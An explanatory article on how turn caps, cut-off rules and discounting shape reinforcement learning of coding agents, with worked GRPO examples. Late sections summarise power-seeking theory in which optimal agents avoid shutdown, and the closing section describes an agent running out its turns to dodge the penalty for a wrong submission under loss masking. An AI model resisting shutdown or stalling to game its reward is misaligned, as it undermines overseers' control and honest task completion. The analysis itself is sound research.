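# Turn caps and step limits in reinforcement learning for coding and tool-using agents

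## How a training episode with a turn cap works

A coding agent is a language model that writes commands for a computer to run. The output of each command is added to the text the model reads before it writes the next one. Tool-using agents work the same way, but with searches or database queries instead of shell commands. Developers train both kinds of agent by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt is called an episode. A program scores the episodes, and an update to the model makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

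Training systems stop an episode after a fixed number of turns, a fixed amount of text or a fixed time, even if the agent is still working. The turn cap is the maximum number of turns allowed. An agent that reaches it before declaring its work finished usually earns no reward, even if it was close to finishing, so the cap affects which habits the training reinforces.

A turn is one action by the agent, such as a command or a tool call, followed by one observation from the environment, such as the command's output. Some papers call this a "step" or "interaction". Mistakes also count toward the cap. For example, in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), where agents write programs that a formal verifier must accept, a reply with no readable action still uses up one of the agent's 20 turns.

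### From bug report to reward

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in Python projects, and includes one of the tasks in full. The task is a bug in DeepChem, an open-source chemistry library. After a user loads a ten-row dataset, removes the first row and writes the data back with the function `set_shard`, the function `get_shape` still reports ten rows instead of nine. The agent receives this bug report and a working copy of the library, but not the test that will grade its repair.

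The agent's standing instructions recommend that it explore the repository, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source code, rerun the script, think about edge cases and run the existing tests, in that order. An agent following this advice might start by listing the files. Over the next turns it finds and opens get_shape, then writes and runs a short script that repeats the user's steps and prints the wrong answer. It then traces the fault to set_shard and edits the file. (The reference repair adds a single line, which sets a flag called legacy_metadata.) The agent reruns the script, sees that it now prints nine, runs the existing tests, deletes the script and issues the command "submit", which declares the work finished and ends the episode.

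This comes to about a dozen turns for one line of code. Most are preparatory actions, which change nothing the grader checks and contribute to the reward only by making the edit possible. Real episodes tend to be longer. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran two strong models on four collections of bug-fixing tasks and found that most solved attempts took 20 to 60 turns.

After the submission, a grading program runs the hidden test on the repaired code. For the DeepChem task, the test builds a ten-row dataset, trims one row and checks that get_shape reports nine. Song and colleagues also require that tests which passed before the repair still pass. The reward is 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. The grader may have its own time limit. When Together AI trained *DeepSWE* (2025), an openly released coding agent, the tests had five minutes to finish, compared with 30 in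 the official benchmark, and a repair whose tests took longer earned 0.

This single reward at the end is the terminal reward. An episode's return is the sum of the rewards for all its actions, and since every action but the last gets zero, the return equals the terminal reward. The sum is undiscounted, so a success is worth 1 whether it comes at turn 10 or turn 40. Much of reinforcement learning instead multiplies later rewards by a discount factor; at 0.99 per turn, those successes would be worth 0.90 and 0.67. Golubev and colleagues define their basic objective with an undiscounted terminal reward, although in their runs they also subtract a penalty from long episodes.

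### How the reward changes the model

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or one of its variants, which scores whole attempts rather than single actions. The current model makes a group of independent attempts at the same task, each starting from a fresh copy of the environment. Song and colleagues use groups of four, Golubev and colleagues use groups of ten, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a family of NVIDIA models, uses groups of 64. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's group advantage.

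Suppose eight attempts at the DeepChem bug produce two successes. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote, the update raises the probability of writing it again in the same place if the attempt succeeded, and lowers it if the attempt failed. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a probability further once it has moved by a set fraction. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to repair scientific simulation code, sets that fraction at 20 percent for decreases and 30 percent for increases.

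Every token the agent writes in an episode gets the same advantage. A successful attempt reinforces the file-listing command in the first turn as much as the decisive edit, and a failed attempt makes careful reading of the code less likely along with the wrong repair. The method relies on averaging over thousands of episodes, where helpful actions should appear more often in the successes. The update excludes command output because the model did not write it. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu et al., 2026) makes one exception, giving the tokens of a malformed tool call a fixed advantage of −5 regardless of the episode's outcome.

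The variants differ in how they scale the advantage and account for episode length, and both choices matter for long episodes. The original GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Geng and colleagues drop this division because it would greatly increase the weight of an isolated success in a group where nearly every attempt fails. Golubev and colleagues average the update over all tokens in a batch, so a 40-turn episode affects it more than a 10-turn one. Song and colleagues divide each episode's contribution by a fixed constant instead of by its length, so that the update does not favour short correct attempts or long wrong ones.

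If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. This happens often. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with groups of eight attempts. Every attempt failed in 50.9 percent of groups, every attempt succeeded in 7.8 percent, and only the remaining 41.4 percent had a difference in reward to learn from. A turn cap affects these shares. If it is too low for any attempt at a task to finish, and unfinished attempts score zero, the agent learns nothing from that task, not even to be quicker.

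### What stops an episode, and why

Song and colleagues record why each episode ends. An episode can end because the agent makes a submission, because of a technical failure, or because the agent runs out of turns, tokens or time. The token limit applies to the context, which is the accumulated task description, commands and outputs that the model reads before each action. The context grows with every turn unless the system replaces older parts with a summary (compaction). The time limit covers all elapsed time, including time spent waiting for a program to compile.

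The most obvious reason for such limits is to save computation. Training runs each task as many times as there are episodes in a group. One round of DeepSWE's final run had 512 episodes going at once, each in its own isolated software environment, and when several experiments ran in parallel, the load crashed the software that managed the environments. *SWE-RM* (2025), another study of training for code repair, settles on a context of 128K (roughly 128,000) tokens because most problems fit into it and 256K would require more computation. Limits also help keep processors from running out of memory. When Song and colleagues prepared example episodes for an earlier stage of training, they removed those above 80K tokens or 100 turns, which made up only about 5 percent of the solved examples but carried a disproportionate risk of exhausting memory.

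Slow episodes also hold up the others. In the simplest arrangement, which Golubev and colleagues use, the model update waits until every episode in the batch has ended and its tests have run, so one slow episode can leave a whole cluster idle. In ScienceIDE, an episode may rebuild a Fortran program and run a full simulation. Geng and colleagues therefore generate episodes on some processors while others update the model. This reduces the waiting, but each episode still has a time limit.

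Some episodes would never end without a limit. Golubev and colleagues found that when an episode overran the context limit, the agent was often stuck in a repetitive loop. Song and colleagues saw agents early in training write and rewrite their own tests without submitting, and about 20 percent of episodes ended at a limit.

Published turn caps for code repair vary by a factor of five. The cap in Golubev and colleagues' first training stage is at the low end, and those in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and *SWE-Universe* (2026), which trains Qwen3-family models, are at the high end. The table also includes an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives the token limit divided by the turn cap.

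| Training run | Year | Turn cap | Other limits in training | Tokens available per turn (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, first stage | 2025 | 40 | 65K tokens | 1,600 |
| Golubev and colleagues, second stage | 2025 | 80 | 131K tokens | 1,600 |
| *SWE-RM* | 2025 | 100 | 128K tokens | 1,300 |
| Song and colleagues | 2026 | 150 | 108K tokens; 5,400 seconds | 700 |
| *SWE-Universe* | 2026 | 200 | 128K tokens | 650 |
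| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | 2026 | 200 | 256K tokens | 1,300 |
| Geng and colleagues | 2026 | 50 | 65,536 tokens; 2,700 seconds | 1,300 |
| Tang and colleagues | 2026 | 60 | 65,536 tokens | 1,100 |
| Jayadas and colleagues (search) | 2026 | 10 | 8,192 tokens | 800 |

Outside code repair, the caps are mostly lower. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) allows 50 turns in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and 15 in WebShop, a simulated online store. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allows 10 turns for writing database queries, 24 for a function-calling benchmark and 70 for a small grid-world puzzle.

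### Which limit comes first

An agent runs out of tokens first if its average turn is longer than the figure in the last column. Otherwise it runs out of turns first. The few published averages fit this rule. The GRPO-trained agent of Tang and colleagues averaged 52 of its 60 turns per training episode but only about 32,000 of its 65,536 tokens, or about 600 tokens a turn, so the turn cap was clearly the nearer limit. The agent of Jayadas and colleagues rarely reached 10 turns, but early in training the token limit often cut it off. Each search adds five Wikipedia passages to its context. At the start of their longest run, it averaged 6.6 searches and about 6,400 tokens per episode, or nearly 1,000 tokens a search.

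The limit an agent reaches first can change during a training run. Geng and colleagues describe a run in which the agent's turns shrank from about 1,100 tokens to 327. By the end, its episodes averaged 49.5 of the 50 turns allowed but used only about a quarter of the token budget. In code repair, many turns are a short command and a short reply, so agents probably reach the turn cap more often than any other limit, though a handful of runs is weak evidence for a general rule.

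It is harder to predict when a time limit will end an episode, because that depends on the hardware and the model's speed as well as the agent's choices. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which existing AI agents train new ones, reinforcement learning lengthened the new agents' episodes, in one case from 19.4 turns to 29.6. With a 600-second limit, the untrained model never ran out of time, but most of the trained versions ran out between 4 and 22 times.

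### Limits in training, limits in use

The limits are often looser at evaluation, when researchers measure the finished agent. Tang and colleagues train with 60 turns and 64K tokens and evaluate with 150 turns and 128K. They explain that training takes more compute, since every update needs several attempts at each task and evaluation needs only one, so at evaluation they can give the agent more room to read, verify and submit. Song and colleagues keep the cap at 150 turns and widen only the context, from 108K to 128K tokens. The research agents in *QUEST* (2026) trained on episodes of at most 100 turns and later worked through more than 200.

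An agent's score therefore depends on its evaluation limits. When Song and colleagues raised their trained agent's evaluation cap from 25 turns to 150, it solved many more tasks, with little further gain beyond about 125 turns. Raising the context limit does not always help as much. Together AI found that extending DeepSWE's context beyond 32K tokens improved its score by at most two percentage points.

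Training runs also differ in whether the agent knows its limit. The standing instructions published by Golubev and colleagues explain how to submit but don't mention a cap. An agent with such instructions can count its past turns in the context, but it can learn roughly when episodes end only from rewards. Song and colleagues instead add a line to every observation giving the current turn number, the maximum and the number of turns remaining. Zhu and colleagues put the total and remaining budget into the prompt. Tang and colleagues use automatic reminders to reserve some turns for checking and submission.

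## What a turn costs when late success counts as much as early success

Nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026). *EPO* (2025), which trains agents on text games, is typical. With a terminal reward, taking another turn therefore doesn't directly lower the agent's return. But under a turn cap, each turn the agent uses leaves one fewer for later, and how much that lowers its expected return changes over the course of an episode.

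### The price of a turn

The effect of a wasted turn is easy to compute in a guessing game where the agent has to find a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. The best method is binary search, which guesses the middle of the remaining range each time and can find any of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers in n guesses. Six guesses are always enough, five succeed 62 percent of the time (31 of 50 numbers), and four succeed 30 percent of the time. If the agent has six turns left when it starts searching, wasting one lowers its chance of success from 100 to 62 percent. If it has 20 turns left, it can waste 14 and still be sure to find the number. With 50 turns, it could count up from 1 and still earn the full reward.

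Let V(s, n) be the highest probability of success the agent can reach from situation s with n turns left. A turn that achieves nothing leaves the agent in s with n − 1 turns, so it lowers this probability by V(s, n) − V(s, n − 1), which is the turn's opportunity cost. If the agent has not yet submitted, V(s, 0) is zero, so the losses from wasting all n turns add up to V(s, n), which is at most 1. With 100 turns left, the average loss per turn is at most 0.01, and no more than ten turns can have a loss of 0.1 or more.

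Wasting a turn lowers the chance of success most when the agent has about as many turns left as the rest of the task requires. It does less harm when the agent has plenty of turns left, or too few to have much chance of succeeding. For example, an agent that has one guess left and knows nothing about the number has a 2 percent chance of getting it right, so wasting that last guess loses only those 2 percentage points.

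The training update compares rewards and doesn't compute V, so slowness matters only when it leads to cut-off episodes. If all eight attempts at a bug submit a correct repair, the fastest after 15 turns and the slowest after 45, they all earn 1 and every group advantage is zero. The agent can learn to save turns only from tasks where some attempts run out of turns and others succeed. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for agents, write that using GRPO on whole episodes fixes the discount factor at 1 and so removes the incentive to solve problems quickly. That is a little too strong when the cap is tight, and they note that developers who use GRPO adjust the turn cap to get efficient behaviour.

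### When setup is worth its turns

The same reasoning applies to preparatory actions. Suppose an agent repairing a bug needs two turns per attempt, one to make an edit and one to run a quick test that shows whether the edit worked. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. If the agent first uses six turns for setup, such as installing missing packages and writing a script that reproduces the error, each later attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. Attempts are independent, and submission takes one turn.

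Under a cap of T turns, the agent can make (T − 1)/2 attempts without setup or (T − 7)/2 attempts after setup, rounded down. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8ᵏ without setup and 1 − 0.5ᵏ with it. The last column of the table shows how much the better plan's probability of success falls if the cap is one turn lower.

| Turn cap | Attempts without setup | Success without setup | Attempts after setup | Success with setup | Loss from one turn fewer |
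|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.79 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.89 | 7 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 41 | 20 | 0.99 | 17 | 1.00 | under 0.001 |

At a cap of 7 turns, setup uses up all the time for attempts. At 9 turns there is time for one good attempt, but four poor ones are still better. Setup becomes the better plan at 11 turns, and the eleventh turn is worth more than the ninth because it makes the change of plan worthwhile. (Attempts take two turns, so at even caps the last turn is worth nothing.)

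The advantage of setup rises from 0.08 at a cap of 11 turns to a peak of 0.15 at around 15. It then falls to 0.10 at 21 and 0.01 at 41, because an agent with enough turns eventually succeeds even with poor attempts. This assumes that unprepared attempts have some chance of success. If the agent can't run the project at all until it has installed the missing packages, setup remains necessary however high the cap is.

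### Discounting and fixed prices

A discount factor γ below 1 makes success worth less with each turn the agent takes, even when it has plenty of turns left. This happens only because the episode ends when the agent finishes, so a success is worth γ raised to the power of the finishing time. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that if the terminal reward always arrives at the same fixed time, discounting doesn't change which behaviour is best, since it shrinks every success by the same factor.

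*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "length tax" for the credit lost when an agent takes an extra turn that leaves the environment unchanged, such as a query. The extra turn delays all later rewards by one turn, which reduces the credit that earlier turns receive from those rewards by a fraction 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The reduction is 5 percent at γ = 0.95 and zero at γ = 1. It is the same whether the agent has two turns left or 200, and it doesn't depend on what the agent learned from the query.

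In the repair example with a cap of 21 turns, a discount factor of 0.95 makes skipping setup the better choice. The expected discounted reward is 0.59 without setup and 0.57 with it. At this discount factor, setup is never the better opening, no matter how high the cap. With a discount factor of 0.99, setup is still better at 21 turns, with an expected discounted reward of 0.89, compared with 0.82 without it.

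With no cap, both plans take 11 turns on average (five attempts and a submission without setup, or setup, two attempts and a submission), so a fixed penalty per turn lowers their average returns equally. At a cap of 21 turns, a penalty of 0.01 per turn leaves the plan with setup ahead, 0.88 to 0.79. Discounting, by contrast, favours the plan without setup because its finishing time varies more. That plan sometimes succeeds on the first attempt, and under discounting, finishing a few turns earlier than average gains more than finishing the same number of turns later loses.

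Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest that the discount factor matters in practice. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests across simulated apps, such as moving one alarm and disabling the others. Their method reruns the task's checks after each turn and gives credit for progress as well as final success. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 1, the share of test tasks completed fell by about 3 percentage points for the smallest model, 10 for the middle one and 13 for the largest.

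The training data show how this came about. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit more than 90 percent of the time. When Ma and colleagues recomputed the credit for the same attempts without discounting, that share fell to between 5 and 16 percent. The models duly learned to use fewer turns, and the harder tasks suffered most in relative terms:

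| Tasks (9-billion-parameter model) | Turns, undiscounted | Turns, discounted | Success, undiscounted | Success, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The cap in training was 50 turns, so the agents trained without discounting had many turns to spare on average. Most of the turns that discounting removed probably didn't bring attempts close to the cap, and some were evidently useful. The experiment isn't a clean test of a discounted terminal reward, though, because Ma and colleagues discounted only the part of the credit that differs between turns, not the comparison between whole attempts.

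Two other studies found that discounting shortened the work without this damage. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model played the guessing game described above. Lower discount factors led to fewer turns, close to the 5.6 they give as the optimum for binary search. But binary search is both the fastest and the most reliable method, so the model loses nothing useful by finishing sooner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that discounting shortened models' written reasoning at equal accuracy in single-response tasks. For each model and dataset, the researchers tried several discount factors and, among those that matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy, kept the one with the shortest responses. The result therefore doesn't show that an arbitrary discount factor would be harmless. Discounting seems safest when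 it mildly favors the faster of equally successful methods, and riskiest when the agent needs turns to gather information.

### Why the remaining time matters

The best plan in the repair example depends on the cap, but the bug report and the code are the same whether the cap is 7 turns or 21. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem in small games and simulated robots. Pardo and colleagues start from the requirement that an agent's state should contain everything that affects what can happen next, which includes the remaining time if the episode will end at a fixed time. Without the remaining time, the agent can't distinguish having 50 turns left from having one left in the same situation, and cut-offs seem to it to happen at random. They call an agent time-aware if its input includes the remaining time.

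The Last Moment problem is a simple example. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further turn there gives a reward of -1. In a ten-turn episode, an agent that jumps on the first turn ends with a total of -8, while one that jumps on the tenth ends with 1. A time-aware agent can learn to wait for nine turns and then jump. An agent that can't tell the turns apart does best by never jumping, and earns 0.

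The Queue of Cars problem is closer to code repair, because its only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The agent drives a car in a queue, nine slots from its exit. If it stays in the queue, it moves forward one slot with probability 0.5 and cannot crash. If it overtakes, it moves forward with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.1 it crashes and the episode ends. With unlimited time, a car that stays in the queue always reaches the exit, while one that always overtakes gets there only about 35 percent of the time.

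Near the turn limit, the risk of overtaking can be worth taking. One slot from the exit with one turn left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5. With two turns left, waiting first and overtaking only if that fails succeeds with probability 0.90, compared with 0.88 for overtaking straight away. There is no penalty for using a turn in either case. The second turn changes the best choice because it lets the agent try the safe option first.

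Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that, unlike GRPO, also trains a network to predict future rewards. The time-aware agents learned to choose based on both their position and the remaining time. The other agents learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position, and these mixtures differed between training runs.

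The same position leads to a high reward when there is time left and a low one when there isn't, so a prediction network that isn't given the remaining time learns an average of the two. Across 19 simulated robot tasks, adding the remaining time as an input often made PPO perform better and more stably. The difference was largest without discounting, where PPO without this input often failed badly. GRPO doesn't train a prediction network. It uses the complete reward of each episode, which avoids errors from wrong predictions. But Pardo and colleagues point out that methods using complete rewards still can't solve the Last Moment problem without the remaining time as an input.

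### Limits that belong to the task and limits that serve training

An agent that knows when the episode will end can also learn habits that make sense only at the end. One of the simulated robots, Hopper, has a single leg and earns reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues trained a time-aware version in episodes of 300 time steps. It learned to hop efficiently and then, just before the limit, to throw itself forward in what they call a "photo finish", which would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued.

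Whether the photo-finish dive is a mistake depends on why the limit exists. If the task ends after 300 steps, the dive gains distance with no downside, so the agent should observe the time and use it. If the developers want a robot that can hop indefinitely, and they stop episodes only to save time or vary its starting positions, the dive is an unwanted behavior caused by the training limit.

For the second kind of limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend partial-episode bootstrapping. When the time limit interrupts an episode, the update adds the prediction network's estimate of the reward that would have followed. When the robot falls, the update counts no future reward, because the episode has ended. With this method, a Hopper trained in episodes of a few hundred steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In another task, where a ball had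 to push a cube to one target after another, agents trained this way in 50-step episodes reached far more targets in 1,000-step tests than agents trained the standard way.

The turn cap of a coding agent falls between a limit that is part of the task and one that only serves training. A bug repair ends naturally when the agent submits it. A user who pays for computation has some reason to want the repair soon, but rarely needs it by exactly turn 60. Tang and colleagues raise the cap for evaluation, which suggests that the lower cap mainly serves training. But if an episode that reaches the lower cap earns nothing, the terminal reward makes that cap part of the task. An agent trained this way could learn to skip setup that would help under the higher cap, much as Hopper learned to dive.

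Training software can distinguish an episode that ended naturally from one stopped by a limit. The environments in GEM, for example, return a different signal for each. Partial-episode bootstrapping also needs an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned had the episode continued, and GRPO has no value network to supply one. Developers who use GRPO therefore need another way to decide what an unfinished episode is worth.

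### What a language-model agent can work out for itself

Pardo and colleagues note that if the time limit never varies, an agent can work out the time remaining from the time elapsed since the start of the episode. This matters more for language models than for their robots, because a coding agent has its past turns in its context, while a robot controller that sees only its current position and speed can't tell how much time has passed. If every training episode had a cap of 50 turns, a coding agent that sees 45 earlier commands can infer that five turns are left.

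The agent may not need an exact turn count. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons why agents that don't know the time often do reasonably well. For example, the limit may be too long to matter, the observations may contain clues to the time, or the agent may seldom meet the same situation at different times. The last two fit coding agents well because their context keeps growing, so two moments in an episode rarely look alike.

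But counting elapsed turns isn't enough if the cap changes between tasks, or if a token or time limit often comes first. It can also mislead an agent whose users set a different cap from the one in training, and it is harder when the system has replaced the early history with a summary. Developers can avoid these problems by stating the limit, as Song and colleagues do with a line in every observation. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit part of the problem definition. The state consists of the environment's state and the remaining budget, each action reduces the budget by the amount it uses, and the agent reads the total and remaining amounts at every turn. The method doesn't discount rewards, so pressure to finish early comes only from the budget and any penalties attached to it.

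The repair example shows roughly how much an agent gains from knowing the cap. Suppose the cap is 7 or 21 turns with equal probability. An agent that always starts with setup succeeds about half the time, since it always fails under the short cap and almost always succeeds under the long one. An agent that never does setup has an average success rate of 0.69. An agent that knows the cap can skip setup at 7 turns and do it at 21, which gives 0.74. Knowing the cap therefore raises the average success rate by 0.05 for an agent that has to choose one of these two plans at the start.

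An agent that doesn't know the cap can recover most of this by changing plan later. It first makes three attempts without setup, which take six turns. If one works, it submits by turn 7, in time for either cap. If all three fail, it starts the setup. Under the short cap the episode ends there, but it would have failed anyway. Under the long cap the agent still has time for the setup, four better attempts and a submission, and succeeds with probability 0.97 overall. The average over the two caps is 0.73, only 0.01 below the result for an agent that knows the cap. The plan works this well because three attempts without setup happen to fit exactly into the shorter cap. Where early attempts take more turns or leave behind changes that interfere with later ones, finding out the cap by continuing to work would lower the average more.

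### Long horizons and the value of options

Preparatory actions also appear in a broader argument about advanced AI, which holds that agents with very different goals would all gain from acquiring options and resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version that considers the best behaviour under many possible reward functions. An agent with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the next state. If the rewards of different states are independent and follow the same distribution, it has no general reason to prefer a state with many options to one with few. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future can ignore the reward it gives up on the way to a good position, so only where it can end up matters. Shutdown leads to a single final state, while continuing to run usually leads to many possible ones, so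 for most reward functions the best behaviour avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents with discount factors near 1 tend to accumulate resources. The setup in the repair example is similar on a small scale, since it brings no reward by itself and helps only if enough turns follow.

Raising a turn cap doesn't necessarily make a coding agent seek power. Turner and colleagues' result concerns most possible reward functions, while a coding agent trains on a particular one. That reward arrives when the agent ends the episode by submitting, so the agent gains nothing by continuing after a correct repair. Preparing can also become less advantageous when turns are plentiful, as in the repair example. Even for agents that generally seek power, the theory may predict little about a given choice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in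 many situations no option clearly gives more power than another, though the prediction becomes more useful if agents have a chance of near-absolute power.

A trained network's behaviour also differs from optimal behaviour. Turner and colleagues' theorems cover optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments, whereas a coding agent sees only the output of its commands. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the optimality requirement and shows that similar tendencies arise whenever changing parameters, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's decisions from one set of outcomes to a larger set. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a trained network need not have reward as its goal, because the reward only determines how training changes the network.

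*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the argument to an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards. In its model, more of these goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation when the discount factor is higher. But the model relies on three assumptions that haven't been established for coding agents: the agent has learned a goal at all, every consistent goal is equally likely, and the new situation can't lead back to any state the agent saw in training.

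GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces in some of its attempts. If an agent never tries the six-turn setup, it won't learn to use it, even when a cap of 21 turns makes the setup worthwhile. An agent that does try the setup may do it badly at first and earn less reward than it would have without it. A longer horizon therefore raises the potential reward for preparation, but only experiments can show whether a trained agent prepares more.

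## How the training update treats an unfinished episode

When a turn cap stops a coding agent, the repository still contains the agent's edits, which may already fix the bug. The training software has to assign a reward to this unfinished episode. That reward also affects the finished attempts in the same group, because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group average.

### Five rules

The simplest rule gives a cut-off episode a reward of 0, the same as a wrong submission. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from models trained on code repair, terminal tasks and mathematics. A program runs a fixed series of checks on each episode, and the first check that fails sets the reward. An episode that reaches the turn or time limit gets 0, while one that the agent ends before making a minimum number of tool calls gets −0.1.

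Loss masking leaves the tokens of a cut-off episode out of the update, and it comes in two versions. Under mask-and-keep, the episode's reward (usually 0) still counts towards the group average. Under mask-and-drop, the average covers only the episodes that ended in a submission.

Forced submission means grading the repository as the agent left it. Song and colleagues' version gives a correct patch half the normal reward. *TreeFlex* (2026), which trains agents to move between alternative lines of work, also runs an earlier system, FoldAgent, with its original prompt. In those runs, it grades the final files whether or not the agent has declared itself finished, and correct work gets the full reward. But the TreeFlex agent gets 0 if it has no approved proposal.

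The harshest rule is a cut-off penalty, which gives an unfinished episode a lower reward than a wrong submission. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a report on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, uses a negative reward for responses that exceed the maximum length. Golubev and colleagues' penalty on long episodes has a similar effect because it reaches −1 at the turn cap. A negative reward discourages cut-offs in particular only if wrong submissions receive a higher reward. In *RetroAgent* (2026), an agent plans how to synthesise a chemical from available building blocks. Every episode without a complete route receives −1 or less, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early.

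### The same eight attempts under each rule

Suppose eight attempts at the DeepChem bug produce three correct submissions and three wrong ones, and the turn cap stops the other two. One of those two has already fixed the bug and is still running tests when it is stopped.

Suppose a group of eight attempts has three correct submissions, three wrong ones and two cut-off episodes. If the cut-off episodes get zero reward, the group average is 3/8, or 0.375, so a correct submission has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and every other attempt has −0.375. Masking the cut-off episodes and dropping them from the average raises it to 3/6, or 0.5. If they are instead forced to submit, and one is correct and earns half reward, the total is 3.5 and the average is 0.4375. A penalty of −1 for each cut-off episode lowers the average to 0.125.

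The last column of the table measures how strongly each rule favours submission in this group. It is the average advantage of the six submitted episodes minus the average advantage of the two cut-off ones, counting a masked episode's advantage as 0.

| Rule | Correct submission | Wrong submission | Cut off, correct patch | Cut off, wrong patch | Push towards submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
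| Zero reward | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0.5 |
| Mask-and-keep | +0.625 | −0.375 | none | none | 0.125 |
| Mask-and-drop | +0.5 | −0.5 | none | none | 0 |
| Forced submission, half reward | +0.5625 | −0.4375 | +0.0625 | −0.4375 | 0.25 |
| Cut-off reward of −1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −1.125 | −1.125 | 1.5 |

Song and colleagues and Together AI compare each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in its group. This changes no signs in the table, but it multiplies every unmasked advantage by 8/7 in a group of eight, or by 6/5 under mask-and-drop, where only six attempts remain.

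If a cut-off episode gets zero reward, the update makes the edit that fixed the bug less likely, exactly as if it had been wrong. Longer episodes can make this worse. If the two cut-off episodes lasted 50 turns each and the six others averaged 25, the cut-off ones contain 40 percent of all turns. In an update that averages over tokens, they then push probabilities down more than the three wrong submissions do.

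Mask-and-keep still pushes the agent towards submission, though the cut-off episodes contribute no gradient. Their zero rewards lower the average reward from 0.5 to 0.375, which makes each submission look better by comparison. The push equals the success rate among submissions times the share of episodes cut off, here 0.5 × 0.25. It therefore weakens as cut-offs become rarer and vanishes on tasks where no submission succeeds.

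With forced submission at half reward, a correct but unsubmitted patch has a positive advantage when the group's average reward is below 0.5 and a negative advantage when it is above. The update therefore reinforces such an episode on a hard task, where the average is low, and discourages it on an easy one.

The penalty of −1 leaves wrong submissions with an advantage of only −0.125. It does the most harm when no attempt passes. In a group of six wrong submissions and two cut-off episodes with wrong patches, zero reward or either form of masking makes every advantage zero, so the agent learns nothing. With the penalty, the average reward is −0.25, so each wrong submission has an advantage of +0.25 and each cut-off episode −0.75. The update then makes the agent more likely to submit a wrong patch. In Tang and colleagues' training run, every attempt failed in about half of the groups.

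A smaller penalty reduces the problem only if the algorithm doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The original GRPO does divide, so the size of the penalty has no effect in this group of six wrong submissions and two cut-offs. With a reward of either −0.2 or −1 for each cut-off, the advantages are about +0.58 for a wrong submission and −1.73 for a cut-off.

Forced submission can also provide a signal when no attempt submits a correct patch on its own. If one of the two cut-off episodes contains a correct patch, that episode gets an advantage of +0.4375 and the other seven attempts get −0.0625 each. The agent learns from a repair that would go unrewarded under every other rule in the table, but the update also reinforces whatever the agent did after the repair, including any needless testing.

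### Running out the clock

Masking lets an agent avoid the penalty for a wrong submission by using up its turns. Suppose an agent near the cap has a patch that is correct with probability *p*. Under mask-and-keep, with a group average of 0.375, submitting has an expected advantage of *p* − 0.375. Running out of turns has no effect on the update, so submitting is the worse choice whenever *p* is below 0.375. Under mask-and-drop, the threshold is 0.5. Both thresholds ignore the small effect of the episode's own reward on the average. Under zero reward, submitting is never worse than running out of turns.

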